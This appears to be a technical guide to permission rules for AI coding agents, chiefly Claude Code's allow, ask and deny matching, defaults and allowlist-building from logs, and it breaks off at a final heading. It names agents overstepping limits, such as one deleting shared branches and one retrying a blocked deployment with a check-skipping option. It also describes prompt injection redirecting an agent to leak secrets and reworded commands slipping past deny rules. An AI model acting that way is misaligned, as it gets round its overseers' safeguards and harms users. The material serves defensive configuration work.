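# Allowlists and Deny Rules for AI Coding Agents

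## What a permission rule is and who enforces it

An AI coding agent is a program that takes a request in plain language, such as "fix the failing login test", and works on it by reading files, editing them and running commands on the developer's own machine. Those commands can usually do whatever the developer's account can do, including deleting work, publishing code and sending passwords to a stranger. These agents therefore have a permission system, which decides whether each action runs immediately, waits for the developer's approval or is blocked. Developers configure this system by writing rules.

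An agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and a harness, the program around the model that receives its requested actions, checks them and carries them out. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka defines a harness as the software scaffold that manages context, tool use, prompts, state and control flow. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the model is Claude, and Anthropic uses the name Claude Code for the harness.

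### One tool call, from request to result

To open a file or start a program, the model must emit a tool call, a structured request for one action, and wait for the harness to respond. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the exchange as a loop. Suppose the developer asks for a fix to the login test. The harness sends the model this request with a list of the available tools and the form of input each one takes. The model responds with a block that names the shell tool and supplies the command that starts the tests. Nothing happens on the machine until the harness extracts the command, runs it and sends the output back. Given the error message in that output, the model emits a call to open a source file, then one to edit it, then one to run the tests again. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call.

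The harness checks permissions after the model requests an action and before the action runs. *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces this path through the publicly available source code of version 2.1.88. The harness parses the model's request, checks permissions, passes an approved action to the code that performs it, and collects the result.

For developers who build their own agents on this harness, Anthropic breaks the check into six steps:

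1. The harness runs any hooks, which are the user's own scripts and can refuse a call.
2. It compares the call with the deny rules.
3. It compares the call with the ask rules.
4. It applies the session's permission mode, a general setting that can approve whole classes of calls.
5. It compares the call with the allow rules.
6. It puts whatever is still undecided to a function that the developer has supplied to give an answer. In an ordinary interactive session, the user answers instead.

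The order matters because a call can leave this sequence early. A deny rule blocks a call even if a hook has approved it, and it takes effect before the permission mode applies.

There are three kinds of rule, one for each possible outcome. An allow rule lets matching tool calls run without a permission prompt, in which the harness asks the user whether to run a call. An ask rule forces that prompt, and a deny rule blocks the call. The allow rules form the allowlist, and the deny rules form the denylist.

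A rule usually names a tool and adds a pattern that describes which commands, paths or domains the rule matches. In Claude Code's notation, `Bash(git push *)` names the shell tool, Bash, and matches commands that begin with `git push`, which upload a developer's changes to a shared repository. Claude Code runs these commands without asking if the rule is on the allowlist, asks for approval each time if it is an ask rule, and blocks them if it is on the denylist.

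An exact pattern matches one command, character for character. A prefix pattern matches every command that starts with the given words. A wildcard pattern contains a placeholder that stands for any text and can appear at the start, middle or end. In an allow rule, a looser pattern reduces approval prompts but also approves commands its author didn't anticipate.

When a call matches several rules in Claude Code, a deny rule overrides an ask rule, and an ask rule overrides an allow rule, however narrow the allow rule is. A developer who denies all uploads therefore cannot make an exception for one. Docker's *Permissions*, which covers the company's agent software, instead gives the order as deny, allow, ask, so a call that matches both an allow pattern and an ask pattern would run there without a prompt.

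According to Anthropic, when a deny rule names a whole tool without a pattern, Claude Code removes that tool from what the model receives, so the model can't request it. A deny rule with a pattern leaves the tool available and blocks matching calls when the model makes them.

### Why an instruction is not a rule

Many developers write their prohibitions in the prompt instead, or in a file of standing instructions that the harness loads at the start of every session. Anthropic classes such files as context, "not enforced configuration", so a typical line like "Never push without asking me" is not an ask rule, though it looks like one to the developer. Anthropic adds that Claude follows these files more consistently when they are specific and concise.

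An instruction is text the model reads alongside the source code, the error messages and the rest of the conversation. It changes which tool calls the model is likely to request, but it can't block a call the model requests anyway. The model might request a forbidden upload because the instruction has less influence late in a long session, or because the model took "finish this off" as permission. The harness enforces a permission rule after the model has written the call. It uses ordinary code to compare the text of the call with a pattern, so the same text gets the same result every time.

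Liu and colleagues conclude that even a manipulated model cannot override the deny rules in the harness, because reasoning and enforcement occupy different code paths. The model cannot change how the harness compares a command with a rule, but it still writes the command, and there is often more than one way to write a command that does the same thing. A deny rule can therefore block every command it matches and still miss an equivalent one. Anthropic acknowledges this limit. It describes a deny rule on a shell command as covering the invocation that Claude usually produces, and says that the rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

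The same distinction appears in research on agents in general. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let users set their own permissions, and sorts them partly by how they enforce a policy. Systems at the start of the scale have no enforcement mechanism and rely on the agent's best-effort compliance, as a line in an instruction file does. Systems further along use a second model to judge each action, and those beyond them check compliance in code or ask the user. Twelve of the 21 enforce policies deterministically, by one of these last two methods. None of the 21 has a formal proof that its enforcement code is correct, so even deterministic enforcement may still have bugs.

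Instructions are still useful. They reduce the number of forbidden calls the model attempts, and they can include the reason for a prohibition, which a pattern cannot. A developer who needs the prohibition to hold should also write a permission rule.

### What happens to a call that no rule lists

No developer lists every command, so the practical effect of a permission system depends mostly on its default, which is how it treats calls that no rule matches.

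One default is to prompt for everything not listed. Claude Code's Manual mode comes close to this. The harness prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, but a built-in set of read-only commands runs without a prompt. The opposite default is to run everything not listed, which Claude Code offers as bypassPermissions mode. In that mode, deny and ask rules still apply, allow rules have no effect, and nearly every other call runs.

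A missing allow rule shows up the first time it matters and does little harm, whereas a missing deny rule can stay hidden for months. For example, a developer might write rules for tests, commits and uploads but forget database migrations, the commands that change the structure of a database. The agent then tries to run a migration for the login test. If the default is to prompt, the developer spends a few seconds answering and discovers the gap in the list. If the default is to run, the migration runs without review, possibly against the wrong database, and the developer learns of the gap from the damage or not at all.

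Security engineers call the cautious behaviour failing closed. Michael and Roesner describe it and least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires, as foundations of permission systems since long before AI agents. An allowlist that prompts by default can follow least privilege closely, because it starts empty and grows as the work requires more access. A denylist that lets actions run by default starts from full access and blocks only the dangers its author thought of.

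The default for calls that match no rule is set separately from the rules, and it is easy to overlook when reading them. In Docker's software, each session's "safety mode" sets this default. For Claude Code, Anthropic warns developers about combining a rule that allows only the file-reading tool with the bypassPermissions mode. The harness still approves shell commands, new files and edits, even though the configuration appears to limit the agent to reading. An allow rule only waives a prompt, and this mode already skips nearly all prompts.

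One intermediate default refuses every call that would otherwise prompt the user, which suits an agent that runs at night with nobody at the keyboard. If an allow rule is missing, that step of the job fails. Another default, auto mode, uses a classifier model to review tool calls and decide in the user's place. According to Anthropic, auto mode has been the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions since version 2.1.283. A developer who expects a prompt for each unlisted command now has to select Manual mode or check that it is already selected.

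An extra prompt does little harm by itself, but people who answer many permission prompts stop reading them, an effect known as approval fatigue. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a prepared environment. At some point in each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing prompts with its classifier, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so developers at work may well do better than 17%. The drop during a session is better evidence of approval fatigue, because the testers had just as little at stake at the start.

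Prompt fatigue weakens the case for prompting by default but doesn't overturn it. Each question about a harmless command leaves the user less attention for a dangerous one. Michael and Roesner also point to older research in which users overwhelmed by prompts granted more access than they should have. A good allowlist partly remedies this by removing routine questions so that users read the rest.

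### A mistaken agent and a misled agent

A rule that is adequate against one danger can be nearly useless against another, so it helps to know why an agent might do harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve. It may misjudge what an action will affect. Instructions planted in something it reads may redirect it. Finally, the model may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing this in practice at the time.

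An agent that is overeager or makes an honest mistake can be called a mistaken agent. Anthropic gives examples adapted from its internal incident log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", perhaps meaning only the copies on the local machine, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

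A deny rule works well in cases like these. The agent believes it is helping, so it has no reason to write the command in an unusual way. It tends to use the common form, which the rule's author had in mind, so the harness refuses it. The agent then has to look for another approach or go back to the user.

A deny rule reliably stops an attempt that matches it, but an overeager agent may treat the refusal as one more obstacle. If it tries again with a differently worded command, that command may not match any rule. In one of Anthropic's cases, a deployment command failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. When the classifier in auto mode blocks an action, Anthropic has the harness return the refusal with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. This instruction is sensible, but it only influences what the model tries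 next.

A misled agent is a harder problem. Prompt injection is text in a file or web page that the model reads and mistakes for instructions. Anthropic's example is a file that tells the agent to send the project's secret settings to a web address "for validation". The agent may comply in good faith. An outsider now influences the command and can also influence its wording. The deny rule was adequate because the agent could be expected to write the command in its usual form, and that assumption no longer holds. A model with a goal of its own would pose the same problem for rule writers.

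An allowlist with a prompting default protects better here, because an unfamiliar command matches no allow rule and the harness prompts the user. Protection then depends on the user reading prompts carefully throughout the session. A broad allow rule can remove even that protection, since the harness checks what a call contains, not why the model made it. The same upload command can come from the user's request or from a web page's suggestion. This is one reason Anthropic recommends using a sandbox in addition to rules. A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and network a command can reach, and those limits still apply after an injection has redirected the model.

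Published designs often treat an agent's own mistakes and deliberate attacks as one danger. Michael and Roesner found that six of the 21 systems they studied have no stated threat model, and that most of the others assume a well-meaning agent that goes wrong through prompt injection, hallucination or both. Whether a particular rule is good enough has to be judged separately for each danger. A deny rule on `git push` is a reasonable guard against an agent that uploads unfinished work, but a poor one against a web page written to steal the code.

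## How Claude Code matches a shell command against its rules

Claude Code receives a shell command as a line of text and has to decide from that text whether to run the command, ask about it or refuse it. Anthropic's permissions documentation, as of 25 November 2026, describes how Claude Code compares the text with its rules. Several details differ from a copy six months older, so a developer who relies on one of them should check the installed version with `claude --version`.

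### Why a narrow allow rule can't reopen a broad deny rule

Claude Code checks the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and the first match decides the outcome. In Anthropic's example, a developer denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers every command of Amazon's cloud tool, and allows `Bash(aws s3 ls)`, which covers only the command that lists stored files. The listing command matches both rules, and Claude Code refuses it because the deny rule comes first.

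With a fixed order, a developer can read the denylist on its own and know that no allow rule weakens it. Ranking rules by specificity would make exceptions easier to write, but any allow rule added later could then permit part of what a deny rule blocks. Anyone checking whether a command is blocked would have to read both lists and judge which pattern is narrower.

A developer who wants the exception has to rewrite the deny rule. In the Amazon case, the developer replaces the broad rule with separate deny rules for the subcommands that delete or change things, then allows the listing command. If the developer forgets a dangerous subcommand, it matches no rule, and in Manual mode Claude Code prompts for it. Turning the broad deny rule into an ask rule is simpler, but then Claude Code prompts for the listing command too.

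Exceptions do work when the broad rule is an allow rule and the narrower ones are ask or deny rules. *Stop asking me* (2026) describes one developer's personal setup, which allows every shell command with `Bash(*)`, and advises readers to add deployment commands to the denylist if they want a check on them. The developer adds no such rule and relies on the model's judgement not to deploy unless asked.

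Claude Code did not always apply the stricter of two matching rules. According to the release notes for version 2.1.27 of January 2026, reposted as *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.27*, an allow rule for the whole Bash tool used to override an ask rule for `rm`, the command that deletes files. Since that version, Claude Code asks before running `rm` in this case. Anthropic's changelog for 6 November 2026 lists a similar fix. When a session has an exact ask rule for a command and a broader deny rule also covers it, Claude Code now refuses the command instead of asking.

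### From a line of text to a decision

Agents often join several commands into one compound command, which Claude Code first splits at the operators. The operator `&&` runs the next command only if the previous one succeeded, and `||` only if it failed. A semicolon or a new line runs commands in sequence, `|` and `|&` feed one command's output into the next, and `&` runs a command in the background. Claude Code then compares each command with the rules separately, so permission for the command before `&&` doesn't extend to the command after it.

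A compound command runs without a prompt only if each part matches an allow rule or Claude Code recognises it as read-only. If any part matches a deny rule, Claude Code refuses the whole command. If any part matches an ask rule, Claude Code prompts the user about the whole command.

Refusing the whole line is sensible because the parts usually depend on each other. If the harness dropped the forbidden part and ran the rest, it would run a command that neither the model nor the user had written. When a user permanently approves a compound command, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval.

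Claude Code also checks deny and ask rules against commands inside other commands, such as a command in the body of a loop or in a command substitution, which inserts one command's output into the text of another. In Anthropic's example, an ask rule covers `git clean`, which deletes files that the version-control program git isn't tracking. Claude Code prompts when `git clean` follows a change of directory or sits in a substitution inside an `echo` command, which displays text. It prompts even in auto mode, where the classifier usually decides.

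Claude Code can split a command for comparison with the allow rules only if it can parse it. It treats `npm test &&` as unparseable because nothing follows the operator, so even the broad rule `Bash(npm *)` doesn't approve the command. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) dates this behaviour to that August release and warns that developers with detailed allow rules may see prompts for commands that used to run. Claude Code also prompts for any command longer than 10,000 characters, because its analysis doesn't extend that far.

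#### Wrappers

A wrapper is a program that runs another command under some condition. In `timeout 30 npm test`, the wrapper `timeout` starts the project's tests and stops them if they take longer than 30 seconds. Claude Code removes the wrapper before comparing the command with the rules, so the allow rule `Bash(npm test *)` covers the tests with or without a time limit.

Claude Code removes a fixed set of wrappers, which users can't change. These are `timeout`, `time`, `nice`, `nohup` and `stdbuf`, the shell's own `command` and `builtin`, and zsh's `noglob`. Claude Code also removes `xargs`, which turns its input into arguments for another command, when `xargs` has no options of its own.

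Many development tools, such as `npx`, `docker exec` and `devbox run`, also run whatever command follows them but aren't on the list. Claude Code compares the full command with the rules, so a broad allow rule for one of these tools is risky. For example, `Bash(devbox run *)` approves anything after `run`, including a command that deletes the project. Anthropic recommends one rule for each inner command, such as `Bash(devbox run npm test)`.

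Claude Code is stricter with a group that Anthropic calls exec wrappers, such as `watch`, which repeats a command at intervals, and `flock`, which makes a command wait for a file lock. A prefix rule like `Bash(watch *)` can't approve these, so Manual mode still prompts for them. Similarly, `Bash(find *)` doesn't approve a file search that also writes or deletes files or runs other commands.

To run one of these without a prompt, the developer can write the whole command as an exact rule, for example `Bash(find build -type f -delete)`. This fails if the command contains an asterisk, because Claude Code then reads the rule as a wildcard pattern. The other options are to approve the command each time or use a hook.

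Deny rules apply to commands that run inside exec wrappers such as `watch`, `setsid`, `env` and `sudo`. Anthropic's changelog from the end of April 2026 lists this as a security change, so a denylist written before that release began to block more commands once the change took effect.

#### Variable assignments

A command can also start with a variable assignment, which passes a named setting to the program. `NODE_ENV=test npm test` runs the tests with `NODE_ENV` set to `test`. Claude Code ignores this assignment when it checks the allow rules, because `NODE_ENV` is among the variables Anthropic considers safe. If the command sets a variable that isn't among them, the allow rule for `npm test` doesn't match.

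Caution is needed because a variable can change what a familiar command does. For example, `PATH` tells the shell where to look for programs, so changing it can make the same name start a different program. A user who allowed `npm test` did not necessarily agree to run that other program. A prohibition applies whatever the variable's value, and Claude Code ignores any leading assignment when it matches deny and ask rules. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule for `rm` still matches `FOO=bar rm -rf tmp/`.

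The treatment of allow and deny rules differs in the same direction at each of these steps:

| What the command contains | Allow rule | Deny rule |
|---|---|---|
| Several commands on one line | Every part needs permission | One matching part blocks the line |
| An unfamiliar variable assignment in front | The rule doesn't match | The rule still matches |
| An exec wrapper such as `watch` in front | A prefix rule can't approve it | The rule still matches the inner command |

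The difference follows from the consequences of each error. An allow rule that matches too little causes an unnecessary prompt, but one that matches too much lets a command run that the user never agreed to. A deny rule that matches too much interrupts some harmless work, but one that matches too little lets a forbidden command run.

When a command uses `>` to redirect its output into a file, Claude Code also checks that file separately against its file rules. An allow rule for `git commit` therefore permits the commit but doesn't by itself permit writing the output to a file.

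On Windows, rules for PowerShell work in much the same way. Claude Code splits compound commands there too. It also recognises common aliases, so a rule for `Get-ChildItem`, which lists a folder's contents, also matches its other names, `gci`, `ls` and `dir`.

### Where the wildcard goes

Claude Code then compares each part with the patterns. In a shell rule, the asterisk also matches spaces, so it can stand for several words. Everything else has to match as written.

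The command `git log --oneline main` displays the history of a project's main branch. Here `git` is the program and `log` is the subcommand, the word that determines what git does. The position of the asterisk relative to that word determines how much a rule allows:

| Rule | Commands it matches | A nearby command it doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| `Bash(git log *)` | `git log`, `git log --oneline main` | `git merge main` |
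| `Bash(git * main)` | `git log --oneline main`, `git merge main`, `git push origin main` | `git log` |
| `Bash(git *)` | Every command that starts with `git` and a space, and `git` alone | `npm test` |
| `Bash(ls *)` | `ls`, `ls -la` | `lsof` |
| `Bash(ls*)` | `ls`, `ls -la`, `lsof` | `npm test` |

The asterisk in `Bash(git * main)` matches any subcommand, even though the extra word makes the rule look narrower than `Bash(git *)`. The rule therefore approves viewing the main branch, merging it into other work and uploading it. It also approves any options before the subcommand, and some of git's options make it start other programs. Anthropic advises putting the asterisk after the subcommand.

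That advice is fairly recent. On 25 May 2026, the sample allowlist in Anthropic's *Configure permissions* still included `Bash(git * main)`, along with `Bash(* --version)`, which doesn't even specify the program. According to Classmethod, Claude Code has warned about allow rules with an asterisk before the subcommand since version 2.1.246. Developers who copied the older sample may still have such a rule, and they could miss the warning. According to Anthropic's changelog, since 26 October Claude Code has shown each startup warning about a permission rule only once per user until the rule changes.

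The space before a final asterisk is part of the pattern. `Bash(ls *)` requires a space after `ls` if anything follows it, so it doesn't match `lsof`, a separate program that lists open files. `Bash(ls*)` matches both commands. That is unlikely to do harm, but leaving out the space can matter more in other rules. If a project has a script named `test-and-publish`, `Bash(npm run test*)` approves it along with the tests.

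A final asterisk with a space before it also matches the command with nothing after it. As a deny rule, `Bash(git push *)` therefore blocks both a plain `git push` and one that names a destination, whereas `Bash(git push)` blocks only the plain one. The final asterisk works this way only if the pattern has no other asterisk. Anthropic notes that `Bash(* --help *)` matches `npm --help x` but not `npm --help`, so a pattern with two asterisks may need another rule to cover the shorter command.

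Some configurations write `Bash(ls *)` as `Bash(ls:*)`. The two mean the same thing, but Claude Code recognises the colon form only at the end of a pattern. In `Bash(git:* push)` it treats the colon as an ordinary character, so a deny rule in this form blocks nothing, because no git command has a colon right after `git`.

Patterns become less reliable the further they reach into a command's arguments. Anthropic gives the example of a rule meant to let the download program `curl` reach only GitHub. The rule depends on the exact beginning of a web address, but addresses and options can be written in different ways, and a site can redirect the request after the check. To restrict access to websites, Anthropic suggests denying the shell's download programs and allowing specific domains for Claude Code's own web-fetching tool, whose rules match the hostname. It adds that strict enforcement also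 requires the sandbox.

### Commands that need no rule

Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands without a prompt, even if the allowlist is empty. The set includes `ls`, `cat`, `head`, `tail`, `grep`, `find`, `wc`, `diff`, `pwd`, `cd` and the read-only forms of `git`.

Users can't remove a command from the read-only set, but they can write an ask or deny rule for it, which takes precedence. In auto mode, a read-only command may still wait for review by the classifier. Read-only parts of a compound command also count as permitted, so `cd packages/api && ls` runs without a prompt if the folder is inside the project.

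Claude Code decides whether a command is read-only by checking the program's name, its options and certain combinations. An unquoted asterisk, as in `*.ts`, complicates this check because the shell replaces the pattern with the names of all matching files before the program starts. If a file's name looks like an option, the program may treat it as one, and some options write or delete. Claude Code therefore prompts when a `find`, `sort`, `sed` or `git` command contains an unquoted asterisk. It runs `ls *.ts` without a prompt because none of the options of `ls` can change anything.

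Claude Code also prompts when a command combines git with a `cd` to a different folder, even if each part is read-only by itself. Git can run scripts that belong to the folder it works in, so changing folders first can change what a git command does. A `cd` that leads back to the current folder doesn't trigger this prompt.

Anthropic's pages have been inconsistent about this. In its late April changelog, Anthropic announced that a `cd` to the current folder no longer caused a prompt, but its permissions page in May still described a prompt for every combination of `cd` and git. The November page includes the exception. The changelog can therefore be a better guide to recent changes than the main documentation. The set also keeps changing. Since 6 November, Claude Code has prompted for `which`, a command that finds where a program is installed, when it has options outside a small approved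 group.

### Six commands under one set of rules

Consider a developer who wants Claude Code to build the project and record changes freely, to ask before it cleans up files, and never to upload anything. The settings file contains these rules:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm run *)", "Bash(git commit *)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git clean *)"],
    "deny": ["Bash(git push *)"]
  }
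}
```

`npm run` starts one of the scripts that the project defines, for example to build it or test it. `git commit` records changes on the developer's own machine, and `git push` uploads them. In Manual mode, Claude Code would treat six ordinary commands as follows:

| Command | Result | Deciding step |
|---|---|---|
| `timeout 120 npm run test` | Runs | Without the wrapper, it matches the `npm run` rule |
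| `git status && git commit -m "Fix login"` | Runs | `git status` is read-only, and an allow rule covers the commit |
| `npm run build && git push` | Refused | The upload matches the deny rule |
| `npm run build && git clean -fd` | Prompts | The cleanup matches the ask rule |
| `SHOP_REGION=eu npm run test` | Prompts | The allow rule doesn't match past an unfamiliar variable |
| `npm test` | Prompts | No rule matches |

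When the model requests `npm run build && git push`, the build doesn't run, even though an allow rule covers it. The model can then request `npm run build` separately, and it runs without a prompt. The developer has to run `git push` by hand.

For `npm run build && git clean -fd`, the prompt covers the whole line, so a user who approves it approves both commands. Claude Code would ask even if `git clean` were run with an option that only previews which files it would delete, because the ask rule's pattern matches every use of that subcommand. To allow the preview separately, the developer would have to narrow the ask rule.

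Claude Code prompts for approval of `SHOP_REGION=eu npm run test` even though the variable only selects a region for the project's tests. The project defines `SHOP_REGION` itself, so Claude Code can't determine what it does.

`npm test` is short for `npm run test`, so both start the same script. But Claude Code compares the text of the command with the allow rule, which begins with `npm run`, so `npm test` doesn't match. The developer answers one prompt and can add `Bash(npm test *)` to the allowlist.

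Other permission modes change some of these results. In bypassPermissions mode, the four commands that match neither the ask rule nor the deny rule would all run. In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside broad allow rules that can let arbitrary code run, including wildcard rules for package managers such as `Bash(npm run *)`. The classifier would therefore review `timeout 120 npm run test` as well as `npm test` and the command with `SHOP_REGION`. In both modes, the deny rule would still block the upload and the ask rule would still force a prompt for the cleanup.

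### What a deny rule on a command covers

When an allow rule misses `npm test`, the developer loses a few seconds. A deny rule can similarly miss a command equivalent to one it blocks, which leaves the developer unprotected against that command. Anthropic is referring to this limit, which also applies to ask rules, when it warns that a deny rule isn't a security boundary.

A security boundary around git would hold however git was invoked. Claude Code comes closer to that by splitting compound commands, removing wrappers and looking past variable assignments, but only in the forms its developers have accounted for. The April change to exec wrappers closed one gap, but others may remain.

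Better text matching can't catch every command that runs. Claude Code checks the command in the tool call, and a program it allows to start can then start other programs without a new tool call. For example, when a developer allows `npm run *`, Claude Code approves a script by its name, and the script's contents determine what runs.

A deny rule gives more protection alongside a narrow allowlist than a broad one, because the other rules and the permission mode determine what happens to a command that the deny rule misses. In the example, the only git command on the allowlist is `git commit`. An upload in a form that the deny rule misses would match no allow rule either, so in Manual mode the developer would still see a prompt. If the developer had allowed `Bash(git *)` for convenience, the same upload could run without a prompt.

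## Building an allowlist from a log of approvals

Many allowlists grow one prompt at a time, as the user tells Claude Code not to ask about a command again. The user makes each decision in the middle of other work and rarely looks at the rules together. The user can instead review the approval history, which shows what Claude Code asked and how they answered, and work out which few rules would remove most of the prompts.

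### What "Yes, and don't ask again" saves

When Claude Code asks for permission to run `npm test`, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", which adds the allow rule `Bash(npm test *)`. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves the rule in `.claude/settings.local.json`, which holds one person's settings for one project, and applies it in later sessions anywhere in the same git repository. Approval of a file edit lasts only until the session ends.

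Claude Code saves rules only for the parts of a compound command that needed approval, so `git status && npm test` produces a single rule for `npm test`. If a part changes to a folder outside the project, Claude Code saves a rule for reading that folder. It saves at most five rules per compound command, so a very long one can prompt again.

Anthropic explains that Claude Code offers lasting approval options only when the prompt can show everything they would allow. Otherwise, the user has to approve the command each time or write a rule by hand in the `/permissions` dialog.

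A user can see the whole pattern and still misjudge what it permits. In *Claude Code (Part 4)*, a walkthrough with a screenshot from January 2026, a developer chose "don't ask again" for `pwsh`, the command that starts PowerShell. Claude Code saved `Bash(pwsh:*)`. Because PowerShell is a shell, the rule approves any PowerShell script. Current versions may no longer offer that rule, but a previously saved rule stays in the file until someone removes it.

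Rules like this accumulate. In *Learning In Public*, a developer admits to having been "overly permissive" while learning the tool and describes a settings file full of redundant and unnecessary commands, perhaps including a few harmful ones. In Apache Magpie, a framework that includes an audit tool for allowlists, the stated reason for auditing is also that people add a broad rule for one session and it stays.

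### The skill that reads past sessions

In April 2026, Anthropic added a skill to Claude Code that builds an allowlist from past sessions. A skill is a set of written instructions that the harness gives the model on request, so Claude chooses the entries, and two runs may produce different lists. The skill appeared in the release notes for version 2.1.111 as `/less-permission-prompts` and is now called `/fewer-permission-prompts`.

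According to Anthropic's *Commands*, the skill scans the user's transcripts, the saved records of earlier sessions, for common read-only calls to the shell and to MCP tools. It then adds a prioritised allowlist to the project's `.claude/settings.json`. MCP tools come from add-on servers that connect the agent to outside services, such as a documentation library or a chat system.

Masaoka (2026), in *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve*, describes a skill that reads up to 50 of the user's most recent sessions across all projects and counts the shell and MCP calls. It keeps the read-only calls, then drops those that Claude Code already runs without a prompt and those that could run arbitrary code. From the rest, it lists up to 20 entries that occurred at least three times, most frequent first.

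Masaoka's transcripts contained 565 shell calls and 52 MCP calls. The skill added four rules, all for MCP tools that look up documentation. Commands such as `grep`, `find` and `ls` appeared often but needed no rule. The skill left out `python3` and `docker exec` because they can run arbitrary code, and `mkdir` and `rm` because they change files. It didn't change the deny and ask rules.

The 617 calls yielded only four rules, and Masaoka doesn't report how many prompts those rules removed. Many of the calls never caused a prompt. The run does show that a strict read-only filter leaves few shell commands to allowlist. Claude Code already runs the most common read-only commands without asking, so most of the remaining shell prompts are for commands that change something or run other code, and the filter excludes both.

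skills.sh's *Claude Permissions Optimizer* is an independent skill for the same job, limited to shell commands. It differs mainly in how it sorts them:

| | `/fewer-permission-prompts` | *Claude Permissions Optimizer* |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions it reads | The 50 most recent | Up to 500, none older than 30 days |
| Minimum number of uses | 3 | 5 |
| What sorts the commands | The model, following instructions | A script with fixed classes: safe, review, dangerous |
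| Where the rules go | The project's shared settings | The user's own settings or the project's, as the user chooses |

The instructions tell the model to present the script's output without reclassifying it. The same log therefore gets the same classes every time, and a wrong class stays wrong until someone corrects the script. The sample output in the instructions lists `Bash(node *)` under "Safe to auto-allow", with 12 uses as evidence. That class is doubtful because `node` runs any JavaScript program, and the same sample blocks `eval` for allowing arbitrary code. The sample may only be there to illustrate the layout, but a user who copied it would let the agent run arbitrary code through `node` without approval.

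The optimizer also measures its benefit as the share of distinct commands that the rules cover, so a command that triggered 64 prompts counts the same as one that triggered five. For a developer who wants fewer interruptions, counting prompts is more useful.

### The procedure

A developer can do the same work by hand or with a short script, and keep control of the decisions that the tools make differently. The steps are:

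1. Collect the prompts and the answers, preferably from sessions in Manual mode. In auto mode, the classifier answers most of the questions.
2. Split each compound command into its parts, as Claude Code does before it checks the rules.
3. Drop every part that already runs without a prompt, because it is read-only or because an existing allow rule covers it.
4. Group the rest by program and subcommand, so that `git commit` and `git push` fall into different groups.
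5. Count the prompts in each group and set aside the rare ones.
6. Sort the groups by what the command can do: read, change something that the developer can restore, publish or delete, or run other code.
7. For each group that deserves a rule, choose how wide the pattern should be.
8. Replay the log against the proposed rules and count the prompts that remain.
9. Read every rule before adding it to the settings.

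The record chosen in the first step affects every later step. A transcript lists all tool calls, whereas a log of prompts lists only the calls that interrupted the user. *Claude Code Permission Tuner* (stephenfeather, 2026) is a script that works from a log of prompts, groups them by the rule that would have covered each one, and removes rules that the user already has. With a transcript, the third step is much more work and requires knowing exactly which commands the installed version treats as read-only.

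Axiomantic's *permissions-from-transcripts*, another independent skill, counts a command only if it ran and returned no error, so that untested commands don't become rules. This could undercount test commands, because an agent fixing a bug runs the tests while they still fail, and a harness may record each failed run as an error.

Splitting lines into separate commands can also make the group totals overstate how many prompts the rules would remove. A line that contains both `npm test` and `git commit` counts in two groups but caused one prompt, and that prompt disappears only if the rules cover both commands. The replay corrects the count, provided it treats each original line as a whole.

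Counting comes before sorting because a command that came up only twice isn't worth studying. A high count means a rule would save many approvals, but the rule could still permit too much, so the sixth step may rule out even the most frequent command in the log.

### Two hundred prompts

This example uses an invented log of 200 prompts from one developer's sessions in Manual mode. To keep the arithmetic simple, each prompt contains only one command that needed permission, and the developer approved all 200. Another version of Claude Code might run some of these commands without asking, and the third step would then remove them.

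| Group | Prompts | Share | What the command can do | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | 64 | 32% | Runs the project's test script | Allow |
| `npm run lint` | 30 | 15% | Runs the project's style checker | Allow |
| `gh pr view` | 28 | 14% | Displays a proposed change on GitHub | Allow |
| `git commit` | 22 | 11% | Records changes on this machine | Allow, on reflection |
| `docker compose` | 16 | 8% | Depends on the next word | Regroup |
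| `npx` | 14 | 7% | Runs any package | Keep prompting |
| `python` | 12 | 6% | Runs any Python program | Keep prompting |
| `git push` | 8 | 4% | Uploads changes to others | Keep prompting |
| `rm` | 6 | 3% | Deletes files | Keep prompting |

Rules for the first three groups remove 122 of the 200 prompts (61%). Adding a rule for `git commit` raises the total to 144 (72%). The remaining 56 prompts are for more consequential commands.

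Only `gh pr view` would pass a strict read-only filter, and it accounts for 14% of the prompts. The other 47 percentage points of the first total come from the tests and the style checker, which both run code. Most of the reduction in prompts therefore depends on the developer's judgement that running this project's tests is acceptable.

A read-only command can still expose the agent to prompt injection. For example, `gh pr view` can show the model a pull request's description and comments, which anyone can write on a public project. A permission prompt does little to prevent this, because it appears before the command fetches the text. Allowing the command therefore gives up almost no protection, but the risk of injection is a reason to be stricter about what the agent may do afterwards.

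The argument for allowing `git commit` is that a commit stays on the developer's machine, where they can correct or undo it before anyone else sees it. But many projects have git run their own check scripts at every commit, so the command can also start other code. A developer who wants to review each commit as it happens can leave this rule out and still remove 61% of the prompts.

`docker compose` manages a group of containers, the isolated environments in which a project runs services such as its database. The word after `compose` determines whether the command displays messages, starts the services, runs a program inside one of them or removes them. Grouping by program and subcommand puts all these actions together, so the developer should regroup the 16 prompts by the third word. If enough of them are for `docker compose logs`, which displays messages, the developer might then allow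 `Bash(docker compose logs *)`.

`git push` and `rm` stay off the allowlist because their effects are hard to reverse and together they account for only 7% of the prompts. The developer can add ask rules for both, so that a broad allow rule in a later session doesn't suppress the prompt. The same reasoning applies to MCP tools. *Stop asking me* leaves sending Slack messages off an otherwise broad allowlist because a message represents the user in public and, according to that developer, the user can't edit or delete it afterwards.

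### Commands that run other code

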